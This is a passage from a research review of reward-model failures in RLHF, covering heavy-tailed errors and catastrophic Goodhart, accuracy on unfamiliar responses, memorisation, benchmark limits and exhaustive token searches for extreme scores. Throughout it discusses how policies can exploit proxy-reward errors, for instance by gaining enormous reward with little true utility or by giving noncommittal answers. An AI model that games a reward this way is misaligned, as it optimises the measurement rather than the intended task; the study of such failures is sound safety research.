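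Hong and colleagues also trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen reward models. With the ordinary reward model, the gold reward stalled in the second half of training, and with the penalised one it kept rising. They then moved to reward models with 8 billion parameters and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes pairs with subtle differences:

| Training loss | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall accuracy |
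|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| BSR, λ = 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| BSR, λ = 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| BSR, λ = 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

A stronger penalty improved accuracy on hard pairs and reduced it on easy ones, so the total barely changed. Hong and colleagues put more weight on the hard pairs because earlier work found that accuracy on them best predicts how well a trained policy performs. The "ordinary" row shows a reward model that another team published, so it may differ in other ways.

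Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions that a set of hidden states occupies. For the ordinary reward model, it was 23.3 on training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench. With the penalty, it was about 33.5 on both. The ordinary model had apparently compressed its training data into fewer directions, which again suggests that direction matters. The benefits of BSR were measured, but the idea that it works by controlling the length of hidden states is still a hypothesis.

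### Features beyond their training range

A reward model can learn to score responses by features that usually accompany good answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example that longer responses get higher scores because they are more likely to contain what the annotator wanted. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that if all the rejected responses are obviously bad, the model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusals but little about subtle truthfulness.

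Such a shortcut can work well on familiar responses and still produce an extreme score on an unfamiliar one. Suppose the training responses have 50 to 400 words and each extra word adds 0.01 to the score. The scores of any two training responses then differ by at most 3.5 points because of length. If the trend continued, a 5,000-word response would score 46 points more than a 400-word one, enough to outweigh large differences in content.

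The idea that real reward models extrapolate like this is a conjecture. A model that scores longer answers higher within the training range may not do so beyond it, because the effect of length could level off or reverse. Hong and colleagues did not test responses far longer than those in training, so their results don't settle the question. The policy they trained on the ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model wrote responses about 3% shorter than before training, so the reward did not drive length upwards. With BSR, the responses were 39% shorter than with the ordinary reward model, and the win rate on a test that controls for length was slightly higher (9.0% against 8.4%), so the ordinary model may have rewarded some unnecessary length.

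A direct test would be to lengthen a response in steps, without improving its content, until it is much longer than any training example. Plotting the score at each step would show whether the score keeps rising.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The harm these errors do depends on how often large ones occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. They ask whether a KL penalty can still lead to good outcomes when X is sometimes very large.

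How likely an extreme reward is depends on the tail of the reward distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, the probability of exceeding x, multiplied by exp(tx), goes to infinity as x grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards under the starting policy are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, another reward distribution exists with a mean as high as you like and a KL divergence from the original as small as you like.

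The proof raises the probability of a reward above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, and scales down the probability of all other responses. Responses above the threshold have rewards of at least t, so they add at least c to the mean reward. The KL divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability rose. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases.

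The table applies this with c = 10. The starting probability of exceeding t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and exp(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Heavy tail: rise in mean | Heavy tail: KL | Light tail: rise in mean | Light tail: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 10 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, moving to a rarer and more extreme group of responses gives the same rise in reward with about 1/500 of the KL divergence. In the light-tailed case, the KL divergence stays near 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light tails, a limit on KL divergence always limits the mean reward, and that the mean reward returns to its starting value as KL divergence goes to zero.

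Kwa and colleagues extend the heavy-tailed result to language models by also assuming that each new token only extends the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Both assumptions fit standard RLHF. If the errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed while true utility is light-tailed, a policy can have an enormous proxy reward and near-zero KL divergence from the starting policy, yet no more true utility than that policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

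This part of the theory doesn't require errors to be independent of utility, but the more reassuring result does assume independence. Weakening the KL penalty then makes expected utility grow without limit if utility and error are also both light-tailed, utility has no upper limit and the proxy reward is continuous. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar contrast for keeping only responses above a rising reward threshold, so the problem isn't specific to KL.

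The theorem proves only that these bad policies exist. Kwa and colleagues say that whether training finds them depends on the dynamics of training. They also point out that a model with a finite context window has finitely many inputs, so its rewards are bounded and can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The practical question is whether the rewards behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that a policy can reach.

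Bounding the reward prevents an infinite mean, but an invalid output with the maximum score still ranks above a correct answer with a lower score. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) studies proxy rewards with a maximum of 1 and finds that the shape of the distribution near that maximum still affects how much harm selection does. It uses "heavy tail" to mean that many responses score near the maximum, so its results don't directly apply to unbounded rewards.

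### What measurements of the tail found

Kwa and colleagues measured the distribution of scores from two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores were approximately normally distributed on 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 7B-chat, but its results on random tokens were ambiguous. A smaller reward model, with 1.4 billion parameters, gave approximately normally distributed scores to random tokens.

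Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so it was supplemented with a search for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own text, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in mean reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model. The gains in the theorem, by contrast, require little KL divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out a better one.

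These measurements suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. If errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, over-optimisation should not occur, yet Gao and colleagues observed it in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues think it occurred because the errors are not independent of utility. They conjecture that responses with large errors often have features that people dislike.

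Light tails are not always enough to keep errors from dominating the highest proxy rewards. In one example, true utility V has a standard normal distribution, and the error has a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of utility, so the proxy is unbiased. But the highest proxy rewards come almost entirely from responses whose utility is between −1 and 1, because only those have errors. Selecting more strictly therefore can't raise the expected utility above 1. Out-of-set responses could cause the same problem if their errors vary more than those of ordinary responses, even when every tail is light.

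In practice, a KL penalty often helps. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies trained on an ordinary proxy reward performed much better with a KL penalty than without one. This is consistent with the theorem, since most measured rewards look light-tailed.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* tested the effect of a heavier tail alone. It raised the absolute value of each adjusted proxy score to a power between 6 and 10 and kept the sign. At a power of 8, for example, a score of 2 became 256. This preserves the order of the scores, so pairwise accuracy stays the same. But training with a KL penalty became unstable, and a higher proxy reward no longer reliably meant a higher gold reward.

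The same paper proves that a Rényi penalty, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more than KL does, limits the gain in reward for a broad class of heavy tails. For the two heavy-tailed policies in the table above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5 and 18.4, so moving to the rarer responses brings a larger penalty, whereas under KL it brought a smaller one. In the paper's experiments, stronger versions of this penalty kept proxy and gold reward in closer agreement.

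### Extreme low scores

The same causes can produce extremely low scores, including for correct answers. In Zhu and colleagues' example, the third response has a 73% chance of losing its only comparison. If it loses, its best-fitting score is infinitely far below the first response's, even though its true reward is only 1 lower and equals the second response's.

Hong and colleagues derive that the pairwise loss also pushes the hidden state of a rejected response away from W exactly as hard as it pushes that of the chosen response towards W. A feature that happened to appear mostly in rejected responses could therefore lower the score of a good answer that shares it. For instance, if longer responses were usually better in the training data, a correct one-word answer might score very low. This is a conjecture, as is the extrapolation of length to high scores.

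Kwa and colleagues found that Starling's scores for the chat model's responses had a longer tail on the low side. They did not grade those responses, so the low scores may have been correct.

Low outliers are harder to notice than high ones because best-of-N passes over them and training makes them rare in the policy's output. Under the standard KL-penalised objective, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 1, a correct answer that scores 10 below the other responses becomes about 22,000 times rarer relative to them. Samples from a later checkpoint would almost never include it, so an evaluator looking for this fault should score correct answers in unusual forms before training starts.

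A very low score can also distort the training signal for other responses. Many training algorithms compare each response's reward with the average reward for the same prompt. Suppose an ordinary correct answer scores 2, two wrong answers score 0, and a correct but unusual answer scores −42. The average is −10, so both wrong answers score 10 points above average and training makes them more probable.

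## How much worse do reward models judge unfamiliar responses?

In tests on fixed collections of responses, reward models are usually a few percentage points less accurate on unfamiliar material. The loss depends on what makes the material unfamiliar, and accuracy rose on one task. Most of these experiments measure only how often a reward model ranks two responses correctly, so they provide little evidence about extreme scores.

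### Translated and garbled summaries

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) at Scale AI published an early measurement in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested one reward model, built by the open-source project OpenAssistant on the language model DeBERTa. They used human comparisons of summaries from a dataset that the reward model had seen in training. To make the material unfamiliar, they machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results across languages.

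| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

In English, the reward model's accuracy was 72.3%, which is 22.3 points better than guessing. Translating the responses removed about 30% of that lead, and translating the prompts removed 9%. The English accuracy is also about as high as such data allow, since Lambert and colleagues estimate that disagreement among annotators limits accuracy on older preference test sets to 60 to 70%.

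Some of the drop may come from the translation. If machine translation blurs the difference between two summaries, the human label for the originals fits the translations less well, and the resulting mismatches are counted as the reward model's errors.

LeVine and colleagues also controlled the size of the shift by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random, with a set probability for each word. At 25%, a sentence about whether a relationship could be fixed contained "juryman", "vasty" and "trombidiid". At 75%, little of it made sense. They don't claim that these random edits resemble any real-world shift.

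Accuracy fell as they changed more words, and changing the responses again lowered it more than changing the prompts. Even with completely random prompts, accuracy fell less than they expected. The reward model could evidently rank many pairs of summaries without a usable source text, which suggests its scores depended heavily on the response alone. Translation had about the same effect as changing 15% of the words.

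Other definitions of "unfamiliar" give different gaps. Dai and colleagues define a response as unfamiliar if the training data does not support every token in it. Accuracy is 75.9% on supported responses and 58.1% on unsupported ones.

### Confidence on odd responses

The Bradley-Terry formula turns two rewards into a probability for each response, and LeVine and colleagues call the higher probability the reward model's confidence. A reward model is well calibrated if it is right in 80% of the comparisons where its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level. To measure this, they sorted the comparisons into ten bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

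calibration error = sum over bins of (share of comparisons in the bin) × |mean confidence − accuracy|

Changing only a few words in the responses lowered accuracy faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident. Changing many words also lowered confidence sharply, which closed the gap. The reward model was better calibrated on very garbled responses than on the original English summaries.

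This is only partly reassuring, because confidence depends only on the difference between two rewards. Rewards of 50.0 and 50.1 give a confidence of about 52%, and so do rewards of 0.0 and 0.1. LeVine and colleagues compared garbled responses with other garbled responses. A reward model could be perfectly calibrated on those pairs and still reward every garbled response more than any normal one.

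### Do preference labels still hold for garbled text?

LeVine and colleagues say it is unclear whether the labels still hold after most of the words have been changed. A label records that someone preferred one summary to another as written. If three-quarters of the words are different, perhaps neither summary is better, and a person asked again might have to guess. No reward model could then do much better than 50% accuracy, and confidence near 50% would be correct. Reward models may therefore seem well calibrated on very garbled text partly because the labels no longer mean anything.

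Small changes can also make a label wrong. Deleting "not" reverses a sentence's meaning but leaves it fluent, so the summary labeled better can become the worse one.

Comparing a garbled response with its original avoids most of this trouble. Almost everyone would prefer the original, so the evaluator knows the right order without collecting new labels. The comparison is also closer to best-of-N sampling when one output in a batch is broken. The evaluator can repeat it at each rate of word change and record the difference in reward as well as the order. The method doesn't work for translations, because a French summary can be as good as the English one.

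### A detector built from the rewards

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs, using a method from image and text classification. A classifier produces one number, called a logit, for each class, and training raises that number for inputs that resemble the class's examples. The energy score is the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of these numbers, so it is low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. LeVine and colleagues put the rewards of the two responses in place of the logits:

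S = −log[exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

They chose this score because it needs only the reward model's outputs. Other detectors require the network's internal states or its training data, which developers often don't release.

| Translated part | AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Responses only | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Prompt only | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Both | 77.1% | 60.2% |

The false-positive rate is conventionally the share of unfamiliar pairs that the detector classifies as familiar when its threshold is set to classify 95% of familiar pairs correctly. At that threshold, the detector misclassified about seven in ten pairs of translated responses.

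The method also has a logical problem, because a classifier's logit rises with resemblance to the training examples, but a reward is supposed to rise with quality. For example, a pair of responses with rewards of 2.0 and 0.5 has S = −2.2. Replacing the second response with nonsense that gets a reward of 9.0 lowers S to −9.0, so the pair appears more familiar. Two good but unusual answers with rewards of −4 and −5 have S = 3.7 and appear unfamiliar.

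For a single response, the formula reduces to S = −r. A filter that removes responses with a high S would then remove those with a low reward. It would remove the response with the highest reward last, so best-of-N would pick the same response with or without the filter.

The zero of the reward scale is arbitrary and can differ between prompts. S shifts with it, so a threshold on S may separate responses by prompt rather than by familiarity.

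The detector did better than chance on translated pairs because they tended to have a higher S, and therefore lower rewards. In this experiment, unfamiliar responses were mostly under-rewarded. The detector would fail on the less common but more harmful case of an unfamiliar response with a wrongly high reward.

### Rewards implied by a trained policy

Some developers skip the separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train the policy directly on preference pairs, and the trained policy then implies a reward for any response:

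implied reward = β × log(new probability of the response / starting probability)

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared this implied reward with an explicit reward model in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using one of three preference datasets each time. They then tested each trained model on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five others.

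The explicit and implied reward models did about equally well on familiar data, where the explicit one was ahead in 52% of the experiments, but on unfamiliar data the explicit one was ahead in over 90%. Lin and colleagues report that the implied reward model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by at most 7%. A test on held-out data from the same source would not have shown this difference.

They also varied the prompts and responses separately. They shifted the prompts by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles, with preferences from the same labellers. They shifted the responses by keeping the original prompts and having two versions of Llama 3 write new answers, which GPT-4 compared. The explicit reward model did better in both tests.

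The difference carried over to training. Lin and colleagues took a policy already trained with DPO and ran two more rounds, using one of the reward models to label new responses each time. The policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implied one.

Lambert and colleagues found a related weakness in DPO models on older preference test sets. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 scored 76.1% on RewardBench overall but only 52.8% on those sets, close to guessing. ArmoRM, an explicit reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored 74.3% on the same sets.

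### What reward models memorise

Accuracy on familiar data can also be too flattering because a reward model has memorised features of its dataset. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this by training the same reward model on 25 different subsets of a dataset. Each preference pair appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from five. For each pair, they calculated

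memorisation = mean probability of the human choice when the pair was in training − mean probability when it was not

If the reward models give the human choice a probability of 0.95 when trained on the pair and 0.40 when not, memorisation is 0.55. Verhoeven and colleagues looked for features that predict this difference in two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. PRISM conversations start with answers from a pool of 21 language models, while a single language model wrote all the responses in Community Alignment.

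In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models gave higher scores to responses from particular language models, broadly in line with human preferences. When people had chosen the response from a generally less popular model, the reward models did much worse on that pair unless they had been trained on it. In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English proficiency or topics that would explain the result.

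The reward models also relied more on simple features when judging unseen pairs. They tended to prefer responses that were long and did what the user asked, and had to memorise exceptions, such as pairs where people preferred a refusal. In the PRISM pairs that the models memorised most, the response people chose was often short, sometimes a single word. This supports the conjecture that a correct one-word answer can score too low, at least compared with a longer response.

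A large gap between the human ratings of two responses also strongly predicted memorisation. Seeing such a pair in training made the reward models much more certain of their judgement, although the pair was already easy to compare. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because memorising would be more useful for subtle or controversial comparisons. The pairwise loss encourages it, since widening the gap between the rewards of a correctly ranked pair always reduces the loss.

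These results come from small reward models with 1 billion parameters, although a reduced version of the experiment with 3-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern on PRISM. The models also trained for three passes through the data, even though accuracy on held-out pairs was best after one, so ordinary reward models may memorise less. The features are associated with memorisation, but the experiment doesn't establish that they cause it.

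### A video reward model that did better on unfamiliar data

Unfamiliar material isn't always harder to judge. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to score generated videos. Annotators marked each video as a pass or a fail. Training pairs contained either a pass and a fail or two passes, which counted as a tie. Paired videos could come from different prompts. The out-of-distribution test used videos from generators that had not supplied training data, such as Google's Veo 3.

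| Reward model | Physics and deformity: own test set | Physics and deformity: other generators | Text alignment: own test set | Text alignment: other generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoliReward | 78.5% | 80.1% | 79.0% | 60.3% |
| VideoAlign | 54.4% | 71.6% | 49.5% | 49.1% |
| VideoScore | 62.3% | 67.1% | 52.8% | 54.1% |
| VideoPhy | 67.4% | 65.1% | 54.9% | 60.5% |

On physical plausibility and deformed subjects, SoliReward was 1.6 points more accurate on the unfamiliar videos, which came from other generators. Two of the three other reward models also scored higher on these videos, which suggests that they were easier to judge. Both test sets should be unfamiliar to those models, because their developers presumably did not have Lian and colleagues' in-house videos.

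SoliReward's score fell by almost 19 points when judging whether a video matched its text prompt. A harder test set probably doesn't explain the drop, since the other reward models did about as well as before or better. SoliReward had a large advantage on its own kind of data but lost it on other data, where it tied with VideoPhy. An evaluator who reports only one out-of-distribution figure, without other reward models for comparison, could draw the wrong conclusion from either task.

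### What the standard benchmarks cover

RewardBench has 2,985 prompts in four main sections. Its chat section compares good answers with clearly weaker ones, and a harder chat section includes rejected answers that look polished but respond to a slightly different question. The safety section tests whether a reward model prefers refusals over dangerous content without preferring needless refusals. The reasoning section compares correct code and mathematics with versions that contain errors. Lambert and colleagues add about 17,200 pairs from older preference datasets, which together count half as much as each of the other sections.

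Some of these pairs would be easy for a reward model that had only learned to recognise a strong language model's style. The easiest chat subset, for instance, pairs answers by GPT-4 Turbo with answers by Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend that benchmarks hold out whole groups of users or language models, so that such shortcuts no longer help.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, and about 70% of them are previously unreleased questions from real users. It covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, following precise instructions, and prompts with several correct answers. Malik and colleagues found that reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on RewardBench.

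The subset on precise instructions comes closest to testing invalid outputs. Only one of the four responses to each prompt obeys a rule that a program can check, such as answering without the letter "u". The highest score among the leading reward models was 66.3%. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 95.8% on safety but 37.2% here, so on most prompts it ranked a response that broke the rule first. The responses are ordinary and fluent, and a reward model can rank them wrongly without giving any of them an extreme score.

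More specialised benchmarks test other shifts. Malik and colleagues list M-RewardBench for other languages and ReWordBench for changes such as typos. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge what suits a particular user. Its scores predicted optimisation results better than those of two older personalised benchmarks, but their rank correlations with those results were only 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO.

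All these benchmarks use responses chosen in advance. None of the main sections of RewardBench or RewardBench 2 is designed to cover rows of punctuation, broken fragments or answers outside a short list of options.

### Testing where reward models disagree

A more recent method lets the reward models' own scores choose the test pairs. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, took 1,000 prompts from existing benchmarks, had a language model rewrite them, and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored everything. Because their scales differ, Luo and colleagues rescaled each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1:

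s = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

For any two reward models, they calculated how differently each pair of responses was spaced on the two scales:

discrepancy = |[s₁(A) − s₁(B)] − [s₂(A) − s₂(B)]|

For each of the 45 match-ups, they kept the ten pairs with the largest discrepancy, 450 in all, and asked Claude Sonnet 4 which response in each pair was better. On a sample of 200 pairs, its choices matched the majority view of three researchers 94.5% of the time.

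Malik and colleagues had tested seven of the ten reward models on RewardBench 2, and the two rankings look very different:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Agreement with the judge on contested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 24.9% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 8B | 78.4 | 37.6% |
| QRM Gemma 2 27B | 76.7 | 74.8% |
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B | 75.8 | 91.6% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7 | 26.0% |
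| URM Llama 3.1 8B | 73.9 | 49.9% |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1 | 44.1% |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score ranked last of the ten on the contested pairs. Across these seven models, the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.32, but that is too few models to establish a negative relationship. The DeBERTa reward model from the Scale AI study ranked eighth of the ten, with 36.7%.

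These figures rank the reward models against one another on pairs chosen to make them disagree. When two reward models prefer different responses, the judge can agree with only one of them, so the average has to be close to 50%. Across all ten, it was 49.9%. An agreement of 24.9% therefore does not mean that a reward model is wrong about three-quarters of ordinary responses.

The rescaling can also affect the ranking. Suppose a reward model scores one response 1,000 and all the others between −10 and 10. After rescaling, all the others fall within the bottom 2% of the scale. Pairs containing the outlier would have a very large discrepancy, so the judge would probably see them, which makes this method better than a fixed benchmark at finding extreme scores. But the gaps between the model's other scores would be close to zero, so the remaining test pairs would be those on which the rival reward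 model had its widest gaps. The rival may well rank most of those pairs correctly.

Luo and colleagues did not measure how familiar each response was to each reward model, though they present their results as a test of generalisation. Some disagreements may also be matters of taste. In one example, about what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff, both answers explain that mass suicide by lemmings is a myth, and the judge preferred the fuller one.

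They also trained a reward model further on 4,500 contested pairs and report that its RewardBench 2 score rose from 56.8% to 59.9%. However, the six subset scores they give average only 58.0%, and accuracy on staying on topic fell by 5.4 points. Contested pairs may be useful training data, but the evidence for a broad improvement is weak.

### Why pairwise accuracy cannot show an extreme score

Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores. If a chosen response scores 1,000 and the rejected one scores 2, a benchmark counts a success, even though a score of 1,000 may be a serious fault. If a rejected response gets an extreme score instead, the benchmark counts a single error, which would lower accuracy by about 0.05 percentage points on a benchmark with 1,865 equally weighted prompts.

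The RewardBench 2 subset on prompts with several correct answers is a partial exception, because its score also depends on margins. If a reward model gave one colour of the rainbow 90 and the other six about 3, the spread among correct answers would exceed their lead over the wrong ones, which would lower the model's score on the benchmark. But the subset has only 102 prompts, and it can reveal extreme rewards only for answers included in it.

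Lian and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy can produce video generators with different motion quality. They compared the ordinary pairwise loss with their own loss, which adds a term for ties between passing videos. This term is smallest when both videos get the same reward, so it discourages very high scores for a few good videos. The reward model's accuracy was 77.6% with the ordinary loss and 78.3% with the ties. But the video generator trained on the first reward model scored 0.17 for motion quality, while the one trained on the second scored 0.33.

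Compressing the scores too much can also hurt the generator. When Lian and colleagues added a term that trained the reward model to classify each video as a pass or a fail, accuracy again barely changed (78.3% against 78.5%). But the average gap between the rewards of passing and failing videos shrank from 3.72 to 2.97, and the generator's motion quality fell to 0.12. They think the smaller gap left the reward model less able to distinguish videos of slightly different quality.

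## Which responses score highest when the search is wide?

Fixed benchmarks are too small to catch rare extreme scores reliably. RewardBench 2 has about 7,500 responses. If one in 100,000 unusual responses had an extreme score, a random sample of 7,500 unusual responses would include no extreme scores 93% of the time, and most benchmark responses are not unusual. Some researchers have therefore searched far more widely, either by scoring every possible short answer or by looking for longer responses that a reward model overrates.

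### Every possible one-token answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard. The models have 2 to 27 billion parameters and are built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 family. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

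Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3's about 128,000. Both include words and word fragments in many languages, pieces of computer code, emoji, whitespace, and control tokens that mark things like the end of a text. Searching every possible answer is practical only for very short answers, since Gemma's vocabulary allows about 66 billion answers of just two tokens.

The table gives examples from the top and bottom of four rankings. GRM is a series of reward models from one developer.

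| Reward model | Among the highest scores | Among the lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| GRM Gemma 2 2B | "LOVE", "felicity", "sonder", "Wonder" | "murderers", "Hitler", slurs |
| GRM Llama 3.2 3B | "freedom", "LIFE", "imagination" | ".assertFalse" and other code, "homosexuals" |
| GRM Llama 3 8B | "LOVE", the end-of-text token, "subjective", ".Nullable" | "murdering", "Hitler", "genocide" |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | "LIFE", "LOVE", "disputed", "opinion" | code fragments, "opioids", "cigarettes" |

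In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, meaningful words received both the highest and the lowest scores, so extreme scores do not always go to nonsense. Even "sonder", which looks like a fragment, is a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

GRM Llama 3 8B gave high scores to some nonsense responses. Its second-highest score went to the end-of-text token, and its top twenty also included the programming terms ".Nullable", ".fromLTRB" and "InterruptedException". A policy that produced only the end-of-text token would give the user an empty answer. But an extra end-of-text token might change the position from which the score is read, so an evaluator should rule that out before concluding that the model rewards empty answers. None of the ten top-twenty lists contains a token made only of whitespace.

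The highest scores were unusual but not enormous. For GRM Gemma 2 2B, the mean score was −5.3 and the standard deviation 1.4 over the tokens that the Gemma and Llama vocabularies share. One form of "LOVE" scored 4.6, about 7 standard deviations above the mean, while the lowest token scored −9.6, about 3 below it. The highest of 256,000 draws from a normal distribution would typically be only about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the upper tail is long. But the tokens at the top are reasonable answers, and none scored far above the rest. Their scores fall in small steps, from 4.5 for "felicity" to 3.9 for "JOY".

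Some of the low scores are more troubling. For example, GRM Llama 3.2 3B gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score, below almost all the broken code. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected responses in the training data, so training could lower the scores of harmless answers containing those words. They could not confirm this because developers document their training data poorly.

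### How far the reward models agree

All ten score distributions had a longer tail of high scores than of low ones, although for one Skywork model the difference was almost zero. The scales varied widely, with mean scores from −30.4 to 16.6, so Christian and colleagues compared rankings instead of raw scores. Every pair of reward models agreed better than chance. Models with similar RewardBench ranks agreed most closely, and sharing a base model (the language model a reward model is built from) increased agreement slightly.

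The comparison between reward models and people used data from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. The data covered 7,530 topics and 1.8 million choices. The reward models scored the same topics as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept.

The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking. Ignoring ties, two reward models would put a random pair of topics in the same order about 78% of the time, while a reward model would match the order given by the website's visitors about 65% of the time. Five reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but GRM Llama 3 8B ranked "Sports bra" first. The topic "Black people" was about 203rd in the human ranking and 6,591st on average among the reward models.

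The reward models' rankings matched the human ranking less closely at the bottom, with a correlation of 0.08 for the 100 topics people ranked lowest, compared with 0.19 for the 100 they ranked highest. Most reward models placed "The Holocaust", which came last in the human ranking, substantially higher. These comparisons are rough because the website's visitors are not a representative sample, answered a slightly different question, and also saw pictures.

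### What the base model contributes

The base model appears to determine some of what the preference data leave open. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) retested the same ten reward models with 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. The pattern reversed for negative questions, and the language models' own word probabilities showed the same difference.

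They then trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference data with the same settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start of training, narrowed, and stabilised about a third of the way through. Mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, which was not enough for a third base model, Qwen. The experiment tested only ordinary words. The base model's influence might be larger for stranger tokens, which preference data rarely cover.

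### Wording and word frequency

Changing "greatest" to "best" in the question barely affected the scores. Changing it to "worst" moved negative words to the top but did not simply reverse the ranking. Many tokens scored low on both the "best" and "worst" versions, and a few scored high on both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder". A policy trained on such rewards could learn to give a noncommittal answer that scores well on opposite questions.

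The reward models' scores were also more sensitive to differences among words that suited the question. For "best", the score changed more steeply with a word's emotional value among positive words than among negative ones in nine of the ten models. For "worst", the slope was significantly steeper among negative words in five. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking annotators only for the better response may make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses. But choosing the better of two responses also identifies the worse one, so their explanation works only if people choose differently when the question changes, which psychologists have observed in other settings.

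Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. The association was statistically significant in all ten reward models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain some of this. After Christian and colleagues controlled for emotional value, the association remained significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The evidence for a frequency bias is therefore strongest for "worst" and weak for "best". Christian and colleagues suspect that word frequencies learned by the base model affect the reward.

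### Longer answers score more extremely

Christian and colleagues also searched for longer answers with extreme scores in GRM Gemma 2 2B. For the original question, answers of two or three tokens reached 9.0 and 9.4, about twice the score of the best single tokens. One was "LOVE" between pairs of asterisks, the Markdown for bold text. The asterisks added about 4.5 points to a word that already scored near the top on its own.

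Without the request for a single word, the highest score was 9.7, for an answer that was recognisably about love but ended with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" The lowest was −17.0, for a string of code fragments. Nonsense again scored low in this reward model, while the best answers were meaningful but often ungrammatical. These searches covered only a tiny share of the possible answers, so higher scores may exist. The results also include no well-written answer for comparison, so it is hard to say whether 9.7 is too high.

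### Bad responses that large reward models score highly

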